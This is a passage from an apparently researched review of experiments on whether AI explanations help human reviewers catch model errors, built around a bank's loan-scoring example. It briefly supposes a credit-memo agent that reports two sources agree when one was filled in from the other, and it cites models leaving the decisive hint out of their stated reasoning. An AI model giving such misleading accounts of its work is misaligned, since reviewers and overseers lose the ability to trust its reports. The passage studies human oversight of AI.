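Even professional data scientists can misread explanations. In an early study, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed data scientists using interpretability tools. According to Deng and colleagues, the participants put too much trust in charts they did not fully understand and wrongly found reasons to accept suspicious model behaviour.

The same thing could easily happen with the payslip fault. Suppose one of the bank's developers sees time with employer near the top of a SHAP chart. The developer reasons that people in new jobs are more likely to lose them, so the model has learned something sensible. This plausibly explains why a real change of job might predict default, but it leads the developer to explain away the fault the chart has revealed, without checking whether the changes of job are real.

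Deng and colleagues cite four studies from 2023 to 2025, including the one by Habiba and colleagues, that found similar misreading and excessive trust. Greater familiarity with SHAP and LIME has therefore not solved the problem. These studies are better evidence that misreading persists than of how often it happens.

Practitioners make comparable mistakes with fairness tools. In one study, some tried to remove bias by deleting the applicant's sex from the data, although other inputs, such as occupation, can still reveal it. In Balayn and colleagues (2023), many ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then used the ones they picked to justify the model. A validator could do the same with explanations by running several methods and reporting the one with the most sensible-looking list.

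Most loan officers and directors know less about statistics than data scientists, so they may misread charts more often. But loan officers know more about payslips and may be quicker to ask whether a nurse has really changed jobs. Several studies in the review suggest building guidance into the tools, such as a note on what a chart measures, when the method fails and what to check next. A note beside the SHAP chart might tell the developer to compare a sample of employment dates with the original payslips.

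### Two kinds of decoupling

Sociologists call it decoupling when an organisation's formal policies, daily practice and results do not match. Meyer and Rowan described this in 1977. A head teacher, for example, can introduce a policy to improve teaching but is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it.

Horneber (2025), in *Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations*, reviewed earlier research and concluded that two forms of decoupling can explain why responsible AI often fails in companies. In policy-practice decoupling, a company adopts a policy but does not carry it out. In means-end decoupling, staff carry out the policy, but it does not achieve its goal.

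If the bank told its loan officers to read the explanation panel and they never opened it, that would be policy-practice decoupling. The bank could discover this by checking its software logs, and might solve it by giving officers more time. If officers opened the panel for every application and still caught no more wrong scores than they did without it, that would be means-end decoupling. The bank would need to know which scores were wrong to discover this, and more time would not help if the explanations failed to reveal the errors.

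Means-end decoupling may be the more common form among companies under public scrutiny. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), an interview study of technology companies, cites Bromley and Powell's argument that people now consider it a moral failure for an organisation to ignore its own policy. Organisations therefore have a strong reason to carry out their policies, but less reason to find out whether the policies work. Bromley and Powell expect means-end decoupling mainly where results are hard to measure. The results of explainability tools are hard to measure because missed errors are hard to count.

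The study is based on 25 interviews, mostly with people whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. They found their colleagues agreeable, and one described the typical reaction as "I'm happy to help you". But this help did not give them authority or resources, and many said that senior managers did not support their work.

The ethics workers faced three main obstacles. The companies organised their work around product launches, so a problem that might delay a launch could go unaddressed. Managers rewarded measurable results, and the benefit of preventing harm is hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations also separated the ethics workers from the people they had persuaded and the colleagues who knew how a system worked. Much therefore depended on how persuasive individual workers were, and those who raised problems took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised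 backgrounds.

An explainability tool does little about these obstacles. It could give an ethics worker better evidence that a model is faulty, but a product manager facing a launch deadline might still ignore that evidence. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* also cites a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2022) in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that their clients did not implement. The figure doesn't measure how many recommendations the clients ignored or how serious they were.

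The interviewees may not be typical. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. People who felt ignored at work may have been more eager to talk, while some of those who declined may have had worse experiences.

### When rules require transparency

Regulation leads companies to invest in responsible AI. Practitioners in several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed used the prospect of new rules, including the EU's AI Act, to win support from their managers. Companies sometimes wrote responsible AI policies and created jobs in the field before any regulator could enforce the rules.

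That investment may still produce only symbolic compliance, in which a company sets up committees, documents and reviews that satisfy a regulator but change neither its practices nor its risks. Deng and colleagues compare this to Edelman's research on anti-discrimination law, which found that employers responded to vague legal duties by creating formal human resources procedures. Courts treated these procedures as evidence of proper care, even where the employers' practices had not changed. Waldman later found the same pattern in privacy law.

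A small group of studies found signs that organisations in finance, human resources and healthcare, all regulated fields, often formally required fairness testing of AI but rarely supported it systematically or assigned people with the right expertise. These studies concern fairness testing rather than explainability, and most predate the more settled routines of recent years, but a rule on explainability could easily have the same result. For example, a bank could write explainability requirements, buy a tool that meets them, and give it to a loan officer who has never learned to read a SHAP chart.

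Deng and colleagues suggest that regulators ask companies to show how they acted on the risks they identified. A bank might then have to document that validators used loan officers' overrides to find a fault in the employment field, and that developers fixed it. Such a record would be harder to produce for show than a certificate that every loan officer has an explanation panel, but it would still omit faults that nobody found.

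### Whether companies with explainable AI do better

Mahuni reports that trustworthy and explainable AI correlates positively with corporate governance, risk management and firm performance, and concludes that explainable AI reduces model risk, the risk of harm from faulty models. That would be important evidence for the tools if it were right.

Mahuni selected listed companies that disclosed AI use and, instead of surveying them, looked for evidence of explainable AI in documents from 2020 to 2025. Each company scored yes or no depending on whether it disclosed an explainability or transparency mechanism. Because the score depends on disclosure, a company that used SHAP every day without mentioning it would score no, even though a single mention would be enough for a yes at a company with hundreds of unexplained models.

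The published tables give regression coefficients for AI capability, governance maturity, the combination of the two, and company size, but not for explainable AI, which is the most relevant factor here. Mahuni states that companies with explainability tools had lower "model risk indicators", but does not define those indicators or give figures for them.

Mahuni's measures of stakeholder trust and firm performance also overlap, because both are based partly on ESG scores, which rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters. The two measures have a correlation of 0.52, but the shared scores would produce some correlation even if trust had no effect on a company's results.

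Even with better measures, a correlation would not show that the tools had an effect. Suppose there are 100 well-funded banks, where 10% of models are faulty, and 100 poorly funded banks, where 20% are. Explainability tools make no difference in either group, but 60 of the well-funded banks own one, compared with 20 of the poorly funded ones. The 80 banks with tools have an average fault rate of 12.5%, and the 120 without have a rate of 16.7%. A researcher who did not know about the funding could easily attribute the difference to the tools.

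Mahuni's analysis of AI capability and profit controls for company size, debt, industry and research spending, which removes some differences of this kind. Management quality is harder to measure, and well-managed companies are probably more likely both to buy explainability tools and to correct faults without them.

Correlations can also make a good tool look bad. Suppose two banks each have 30 faulty models. Validators at the first bank use an explainability tool and find 25 of them, while validators at the second have no tool and find 5. A researcher who counted the recorded faults would conclude that the first bank had five times as many faulty models.

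## Experiments on whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

A company can't count the wrong outputs its reviewers never noticed. In an experiment, researchers know the right answer to every case, so they can count the errors reviewers miss. They also decide at random who sees an explanation, so differences in funding or management can't account for the result.

The usual experiment has three groups. One decides alone, one sees the AI's output, and one sees the output with an explanation. The effect of the explanation is the difference between the two groups that see the output. Suppose people are right in 65% of cases alone, 74% with the output, and 75% with the output and an explanation. A vendor could truthfully report that explainable AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, though the explanation added only 1 point.

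Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured the effects of an AI's answer and of an explanation separately in the same people. Their 27 participants had to find the missing panel in visual patterns. They first answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation. When reviewers call an explanation helpful, they may therefore mean only that they feel more confident.

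### How accuracy can hide missed errors

Suppose a bank's reviewers check 100 yes-or-no outputs, of which 80 are right.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 12 | 17 |
| Errors caught (of 20) | 8 | 3 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 78 | 81 |

A decision is correct if the reviewer accepts a right output or overrides a wrong one, so the totals are 70 + 8 = 78 and 78 + 3 = 81. Accuracy improves by 3 points, but the reviewers catch 5 fewer errors. Over-reliance, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accept, rises from 60% to 85%. Under-reliance, the share of right outputs that they reject, falls from 12.5% to 2.5%.

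Accuracy improves here because the reviewers accept more outputs, both right and wrong, and most outputs are right. If the AI were right only half the time, the same acceptance rates would reduce accuracy from 64% to 56%. The result of an experiment can therefore depend on the proportion of wrong outputs the researchers include.

The bank's gain or loss also depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. The explanations prevent 8 wrong overrides but lead to 5 more missed errors, so the bank loses if a missed error costs more than 1.6 times as much as a wrong override.

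Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, but there was no sign that people had become better at spotting errors.

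Mishra and colleagues also tested a more detailed display. The AI combined one assessment based on a car's photographs with another based on its specifications, and some participants saw both alongside the combined advice. The advice was equally accurate whether or not the two assessments agreed. Yet when participants could see that the assessments agreed, the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 37.5% to 25.0%, while seeing a disagreement made no difference.

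Both assessments came from the same model, so their agreement was weak confirmation at best. A bank could also give such agreement too much weight in its credit memos. For example, an agent might report that the payslip and the employment history both show a new job, when it had filled in the employment history from the payslip.

The explanations in the car experiment described the AI's reasoning but added no evidence about the car. Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which seeing how a model reached its prediction could make people less likely to notice large errors, because they concentrated on the model rather than the case. Scorecards may carry the same risk as post-hoc explanations, since a loan officer who checks that the points add up may not check whether the employment date is correct.

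### The pooled evidence

Single experiments vary a lot, so researchers have combined them in meta-analyses. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) was an early one and covered only nine articles. It found that AI with explanations improved people's performance, but no more than AI predictions without explanations did.

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a much broader review of 74 studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination did better when people were more accurate than the AI on their own, and worse when the AI was more accurate. Explanations did not change the overall result.

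*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles that measured accuracy on tasks with right and wrong answers. It compared AI with explanations to no AI (4,589 participants) and to AI without explanations (7,706 participants).

| Comparison | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI and no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
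| Explained and unexplained AI | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| – studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| – all except those at high risk | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| – feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| – counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |
| – similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |

The effects are differences in average performance divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much participants differ from one another. In the car experiment, the standard deviation of accuracy was 11.5 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 means about 1 more correct decision in 100, and 0.52 means about 6. Most of the benefit of explained AI therefore comes from the AI's output.

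Even 0.09 may be too high. The effect was largest in the four studies that Haag rated at high risk of bias, for example because they did not describe how they assigned people to groups or excluded participants afterwards. Without those studies, the interval includes zero. Feature attributions did best of the three types of explanation, but the differences could be due to chance, so this evidence doesn't give a company a reason to choose SHAP over counterfactuals.

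Haag's meta-analysis measures accuracy, which can improve even while reviewers catch fewer errors, as the bank example shows. It therefore can't show whether explanations helped reviewers catch errors, which is what matters to a validator. The experiments also usually showed participants the explanation, whereas people at work could avoid reading it.

Explanations have a small effect on average, but the effect varies between studies. Five unusual results accounted for most of the variation beyond what chance would produce. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes two earlier experiments and suggests one reason why some tasks differ. In one experiment, people tried to identify deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations added little to what they had already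 worked out.

Before buying a tool, a company could ask reviewers to judge a sample of cases without explanations, see which errors they miss, and look for one whose explanations supply the information they lacked. The bank's loan officers probably don't need help noticing a low income, but they might need to be told that the software has recorded a change of employer.

### Learning whether the AI was right

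Reviewers might make better use of explanations if they found out afterwards which outputs were wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, tested this idea by re-examining the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had reviewed. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 gave such feedback in any condition.

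Berger and colleagues used a measure called synergy to compare studies with and without feedback. Synergy is positive if people working with the AI do better than either people or the AI alone, and negative if they do worse than the better of the two.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Conditions with explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

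The brackets give 95% credible intervals, the ranges that contain the true value with 95% probability according to the statistical model. With explanations, estimated synergy was 0.60 higher with feedback than without it (0 to 0.94), and the modelled probability that feedback goes with higher synergy was 97%. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

Explanations could help reviewers learn more from feedback. Suppose a loan officer learns that several of the model's flags were false. If each flag came with the reason "two months with the current employer", the officer can learn to question that reason, instead of learning only that the model is sometimes wrong.

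The evidence on combining explanations with feedback is still thin. Only 24 of the 370 results that Berger and colleagues analysed came from conditions with both, and the interval for those conditions includes zero. None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so the studies that provided it may have had easier tasks or better AI. Berger and colleagues reran the analysis 12 times, each time accounting for another study characteristic, and the direction of the effects did not change. They still describe the result as a correlation that experiments need to test.

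In the reanalysis, the negative figure for explanations without feedback is fairly good evidence that people in that condition do worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. It is not good evidence that the explanations harmed them, because synergy can be negative even when an explanation helps. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases and a person alone in 65%. With the AI's output the person is right in 74%, and with an explanation as well, 76%. The explanation has helped by 2 percentage points, but synergy is negative because 76% is below the AI's 80%.

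A newer experiment shows that feedback is not always enough. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student passed a course. Each person made 20 decisions after 6 practice rounds and learned the right answer after every one. Some saw only a language model's prediction, and others also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

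The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they saw an explanation, whether the AI was right or wrong. The most persuasive explanations may also have slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, though this finding came from an exploratory analysis. Twenty decisions may be too few to learn when to distrust an AI, especially if its explanations always sound equally convincing.

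Banks have a harder problem because defaults can take years to appear, and Berger and colleagues note that people learn poorly from delayed or noisy feedback. For a fault like the one in the nurse's case, a bank could give much quicker feedback by checking a sample of employment dates and telling officers which flags were false.

### Factory workers and radiologists

The strongest positive result comes from a factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 Siemens workers to inspect 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which had defects such as a missing component. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. Workers randomly assigned to the explanation group also saw a heatmap highlighting where the AI detected possible defects.

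In a second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which contained at least one. They too saw an AI score, with or without a heatmap.

| | Factory: score only | Factory: with heatmap | Radiology: score only | Radiology: with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
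| Right outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one for images with a defect or lesion and one for images without. It matters here because someone who approved every circuit board would be right 86% of the time without finding any defects.

With heatmaps, the factory workers followed more of the AI's correct outputs and overruled more of its wrong ones. They took about five seconds per image with or without the heatmap. Almost three-quarters of those with heatmaps did better than the AI alone.

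The radiologists' result looks more like the invented bank's. With heatmaps, their balanced accuracy rose because they overruled fewer correct outputs, but they also overruled fewer wrong ones and found no more lesions. A hospital that looked only at balanced accuracy would conclude that the heatmaps had improved oversight.

The AI's published accuracy implies that these percentages are based on only five AI errors in each experiment: two missed defects or lesions and three false alarms. On average, the factory workers therefore overruled 4.8 of the five wrong outputs with heatmaps and 4.3 without. The radiologists overruled 2.5 with heatmaps and 2.9 without, a drop that could be due to chance. The factory result is statistically significant, but a different set of five errors might have been much harder to catch.

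Expertise doesn't seem to be the main reason heatmaps helped the factory workers. Senoner and colleagues recruited experts because explanations should help most when people can compare them with their own knowledge. But when they gave the same task to online workers with no factory experience, heatmaps improved balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. The radiologists averaged more than 13 years' experience, and explanations still didn't help them catch more of the AI's errors.

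A more likely reason is that the factory workers could check the explanation. The heatmap marked a spot on the board, and anyone could compare that spot with the picture of a faultless board. A radiologist who looks at a highlighted shadow still has to judge whether it is a lesion, which is the difficult part of the task. Neither experiment varied how easy the explanation was to check, so this remains a guess.

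By that reasoning, the nurse's list of inputs is like the factory heatmap. It includes "two months with the current employer," which the loan officer can check with a phone call. A list headed by "combination of income and credit use" would give the officer much less to check.

The factory result may also be better than a company would get in daily work. Defects appeared in 14% of the images, a higher rate than these workers normally see. People may inspect less carefully when almost every board is good.

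### Explanations written by language models

Language models can produce a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an AI's answer, which sometimes included an explanation, links to sources, or both.

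*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Some participants saw the model's reasoning text or a summary of it. Others saw a separately written explanation that argued either for the answer or both for and against it.

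| Experiment | What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| | Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| | Summary of reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
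| | One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| | Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In both experiments, explanations that argued only for the AI's answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. The increase was larger for right answers, so the explanations had some value, but a reviewer checking for errors would have caught fewer.

Sources had a better effect in Kim and colleagues' experiment, raising acceptance of right answers and lowering acceptance of wrong ones. However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they had opened a source and 24.2% if they had not, although the people who clicked may have been more careful anyway.

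The sources in this experiment also tended to be accurate. A company can't assume that, because Onweller and colleagues found that many pages cited by leading models did not support the specific claim. A reviewer may discover this by opening the page, but the link alone may wrongly reassure them.

Contradictions in the explanations also helped people catch wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half, not two-thirds. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Better language models may contradict themselves less often, which would give people fewer warnings when an answer is wrong.

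In Palod and colleagues' experiment, reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. This result is more favourable to reasoning text than their conclusion that it persuades people regardless of whether the answer is right. The two-sided explanation and the summaries both improved judgements of right and wrong answers, the summaries by a smaller amount, but Palod and colleagues credit only the two-sided explanation with doing so.

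People shown the two-sided explanation accepted the fewest wrong answers, which gives some support to the idea that AI systems should present evidence against their own results. But each group had only 25 people, who judged four wrong answers each. The two-sided group accepted about 7 in 100 fewer wrong answers than the group shown no explanation, so a larger experiment could easily produce a different ranking.

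Participants' opinions were a poor guide to which explanations worked. They rated 83% of the one-sided explanations helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of the reasoning texts, even though a different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards. When people found a reasoning text helpful, they judged the answer correct 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of their judgements were right. A company that chose explanations by asking staff which they liked might choose the most persuasive kind.

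In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read reasoning that contained errors the researchers had inserted. Those who noticed an error trusted the model much less, but those who missed it trusted the model almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning. The hardest errors to notice were omissions of something the reasoning needed. This is a problem because, in the tests of faithfulness, models often left out the hint or preference that had changed their answer.

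The best result for language-model explanations comes from a study using questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people ten logical reasoning questions each, with answers from an AI that was right on six. People who saw only the AI's answers were right 48.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for people who also saw the AI's explanations. The explanations raised agreement with the AI's right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%, and the share of its wrong answers that people corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%.

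Each group had only 20 people, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the improvement is too large to dismiss. The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles, where people with language-model explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors. This was the lowest rate among the four kinds of AI support, although the differences could be due to chance.

An LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. Kim and colleagues' participants could not check a claim about Brazil without opening a source, and Palod and colleagues chose people who mostly couldn't check the physics. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites a similar argument by Fok and Weld that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together because they don't let people verify the answer.

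This suggests that in the bank's credit memos, a line citing page 2 of the payslip is more useful than a paragraph on why new jobs increase risk. Even if the paragraph is true in general, it may lead the officer to accept a wrong date.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People might resist a wrong output better if they had already formed their own view. A loan officer could read the nurse's file and record a decision before seeing the score of 11%. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that make people think before accepting AI advice.

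Most of the recent experiments on reliance already have people decide before they see the AI's output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should, and 20 of them used this order. The main reason is that when a person accepts a correct output, researchers can use the initial answer to tell whether the AI changed the person's mind or the person already agreed.

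About half of the studies used two measures that depend on the person's initial answer. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. For example, a loan officer who was right to want to approve an application, saw the AI's mistaken flag and approved it anyway would raise the second measure.

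*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) used both measures in an experiment similar to the bank's situation. The 306 participants first judged ten loan applications alone. After seeing advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time, they could change their decisions. One group saw only the advice. Other groups had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP and counterfactuals, or could ask about the explanations in a chat. In one version of the chat, a language-model agent wrote the replies.

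| | Advice only | Dashboard | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's right answer | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 63% |
| Average time spent | 22 minutes | 34 minutes | 62 minutes |

Even when people decided before seeing the AI's advice, they abandoned more of their right answers if the advice came with explanations. Those with the language-model agent kept only 11% of the right answers that the AI contradicted, compared with 57% for people who saw the advice alone. Their accuracy hardly changed, because they also accepted more of the AI's right answers, but they spent almost three times as long on the work. The AI was wrong on only three applications, so these percentages rest on few decisions per person, but the drop appeared with every kind of explanation.

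Participants with the agent also had the worst understanding of which inputs mattered to the model. He and colleagues suspect that a fluent conversation gives people an illusion of understanding how the system works. If so, a bank that replaced its explanation panel with a chatbot could make its officers more satisfied but less likely to defend a correct decision.

Everyone in the experiment decided before seeing the AI's advice, so it didn't test whether deciding first helps. That would require a comparison group who saw the advice from the start. Reviews of such interventions disagree about how much they help. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that improved reliance. *Justified or Just Convincing?* summarises the same line of research as reducing over-reliance without helping people to rely on AI more appropriately. People may accept wrong advice less often because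 they have become more critical of all advice, including correct advice.

The order also limits how well most of these experiments apply to companies, because a loan officer who opens a file with the score already on the screen has no independent opinion to defend. Of the 22 studies, 20 used participants without relevant expertise and 7 used a simulated AI. Loan officers may be better than those participants at spotting a strange employment date, or they may have seen so many correct scores that they no longer check.

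Another way to use an independent decision is to never show the person the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tests a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, about as accurate in 2 and less accurate in 3. Among expert dermatologists, adding explanations to the AI's advice did not improve accuracy, while the separate judgements improved it by 3 percentage points.

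Having a second person decide the cases where the first person and the AI disagree can improve accuracy. Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, each person is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The first person and the AI will both be right in 60 cases, both be wrong in 5 and disagree in 35. The second person decides about 26 of those 35 correctly, which brings the number of correct decisions to about 86. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the cases that confuse one person often confuse the next.

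The procedure needs a second person for about a third of the cases in this example, and nobody rechecks the 5 cases where the first person and the AI make the same mistake. It also corrects decisions without finding what caused the errors, so the bank would still need someone to investigate why the model scored the nurse at 11%.

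## Experiments on bias, incentives and the choice to look at an explanation

In most experiments on catching errors, the explanation was already on the screen. At work, people often have to open it, and they may prefer not to. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants could open a source with a click, but most never did. People who do look at an explanation may still override an output for a bad reason.

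### Real loans and an optional explanation

*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) asked people to act as loan officers for a private US lender. Each participant considered two unemployed borrowers who wanted $10,000. An AI had rated one low risk and the other high risk. Participants could follow the AI and approve only the low-risk borrower, or override it and treat the two equally. The loans were real, and participants knew that the lender would act on their response if a random draw selected it.

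Chan recruited the participants on Prolific, a website for online studies. Chan's registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), called for 2,500 people, half of them with a stake in whether the loan was repaid. According to Altiorem's summary of the research, *Preference for explainable AI*, that half received a $1.00 bonus if the loan was repaid, and the other half received a fixed bonus of $0.50.

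Many participants could choose whether to see an explanation before they decided. Some explanations described only vaguely how the AI worked. Others used SHAP to show which financial facts had raised the high-risk borrower's score. A third kind also showed how race and gender affected the score, revealing that the AI penalised borrowers for being non-White or female.

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but about 45% chose to see an explanation. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to want the prediction, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. That gap was about 10 points when the instructions drew attention to checking for bias.

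Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance: someone who doesn't know that race affected the score can take the profitable recommendation with a clear conscience. But people with money at stake might simply have seen the explanation as a waste of time. To test this, Chan gave some participants a version in which the borrowers differed in whether their phone numbers were odd or even, instead of in race and gender. The difference between the two pay groups almost disappeared. It also shrank when the instructions presented the explanation as purely financial. If participants had just disliked extra reading, they would have avoided those explanations too.

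Participants who learned that race and gender had raised the predicted risk were 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%, more likely to treat the borrowers equally. This implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%, so most people still followed the AI. The effect remained after Chan accounted for participants' estimates of the AI's performance, so those who changed their decision had not concluded that the AI was inaccurate. They seem to have objected to how it reached its prediction.

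A bank might welcome such an override, because US law forbids lenders from discriminating by race or sex. But the override helps only one borrower unless a validator hears about it.

The effect of the bonus is also smaller than the phrase "wilful ignorance" suggests. In 1,000 decisions where the explanation would reveal a penalty for race, a fall of 8.8 percentage points in the share of people who open it means 88 fewer readers. If reading it raises the chance of an override by 7.4 percentage points, the bank loses between six and seven overrides. If 550 people in all leave it closed, the bank loses about 41, so most of the loss comes from people who would not have looked under either pay scheme. This assumes that people who avoid the explanation would have reacted to it like everyone else. If they avoid it because they expect it to change their minds, the bonus prevents more overrides than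 this estimate.

Chan also let participants pay to punish other people's choices, at one cent for every dollar they took away. They took an average of 13.3% of earnings from decision makers who had a stake in repayment and accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender mattered. Choosing not to know may protect a person's self-image, but it offers less protection when others can see that choice.

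### Undervaluing a useful explanation

Chan's second experiment removed fairness from the decision. Participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid, and they earned more for an accurate prediction. The AI had labelled the loan "high risk", possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. Participants could buy an explanation to find out whether the gap was the reason.

To measure how much participants valued the explanation, Chan asked for the highest price they would pay for it. In the standard procedure, a random draw then sets the price, and people buy only if it is no higher than their limit. They have no reason to misstate their limit, because it affects whether they buy but not what they pay.

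Participants then learned, free of charge, that the borrower had spent the two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable. Suppose the AI flagged 100 such borrowers, 50 because of the gap and 50 because of heavy debts, and that the first 50 all repay and the second 50 all default. Someone who knows that the gaps were harmless, but not why the AI flagged each borrower, can't tell the two groups apart and gets 50 right by accepting every flag. With the explanations, the same person can reject the flags based on the gap and get all 100 right.

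Yet the amount people would pay fell by 25.6% after they learned about the certificate. They may have felt they now knew the important fact and needed nothing more. When Chan guided participants through the reasoning, the amount rose by 23.7%.

The loan officer in the nurse's case could easily make this mistake. An officer who has heard about the hospital merger on the local news may see no reason to open the explanation panel. But the merger matters to the nurse's score only if the model counted her as a new employee, and the officer would learn that from the panel. Bonuses don't cause this mistake, so changing how the bank pays its officers would not help. A short exercise with a case like the nurse's might help, since guidance worked in the experiment. However, Chan measured what people would pay immediately after the guidance and did not test whether the lesson lasted.

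### Overrides prompted by a gendered word

People in Chan's main experiment overrode the AI more often when they saw that race and gender had affected its output. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether that reaction helps people identify wrong outputs. Participants read short biographies, saw an AI's recommendation for each, and judged whether the person was a professor or a teacher. They earned more for correct answers.

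The researchers trained one model to rely on gendered words such as "he" and "she", and another to rely on words relevant to the job, such as "research" and "schools". LIME highlighted the words that had contributed most to each recommendation. The researchers chose biographies for which both models gave the same recommendations, including the same stereotyped mistakes, such as taking women professors for teachers. A third group saw the recommendations without highlighting.

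Participants who saw explanations with gendered words considered the AI less fair. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a short article by Gallaga from De-Arteaga's university, reports that they were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI than those who saw job-related words. But they overrode right recommendations as readily as wrong ones, and neither kind of explanation made decisions more accurate than no explanation.

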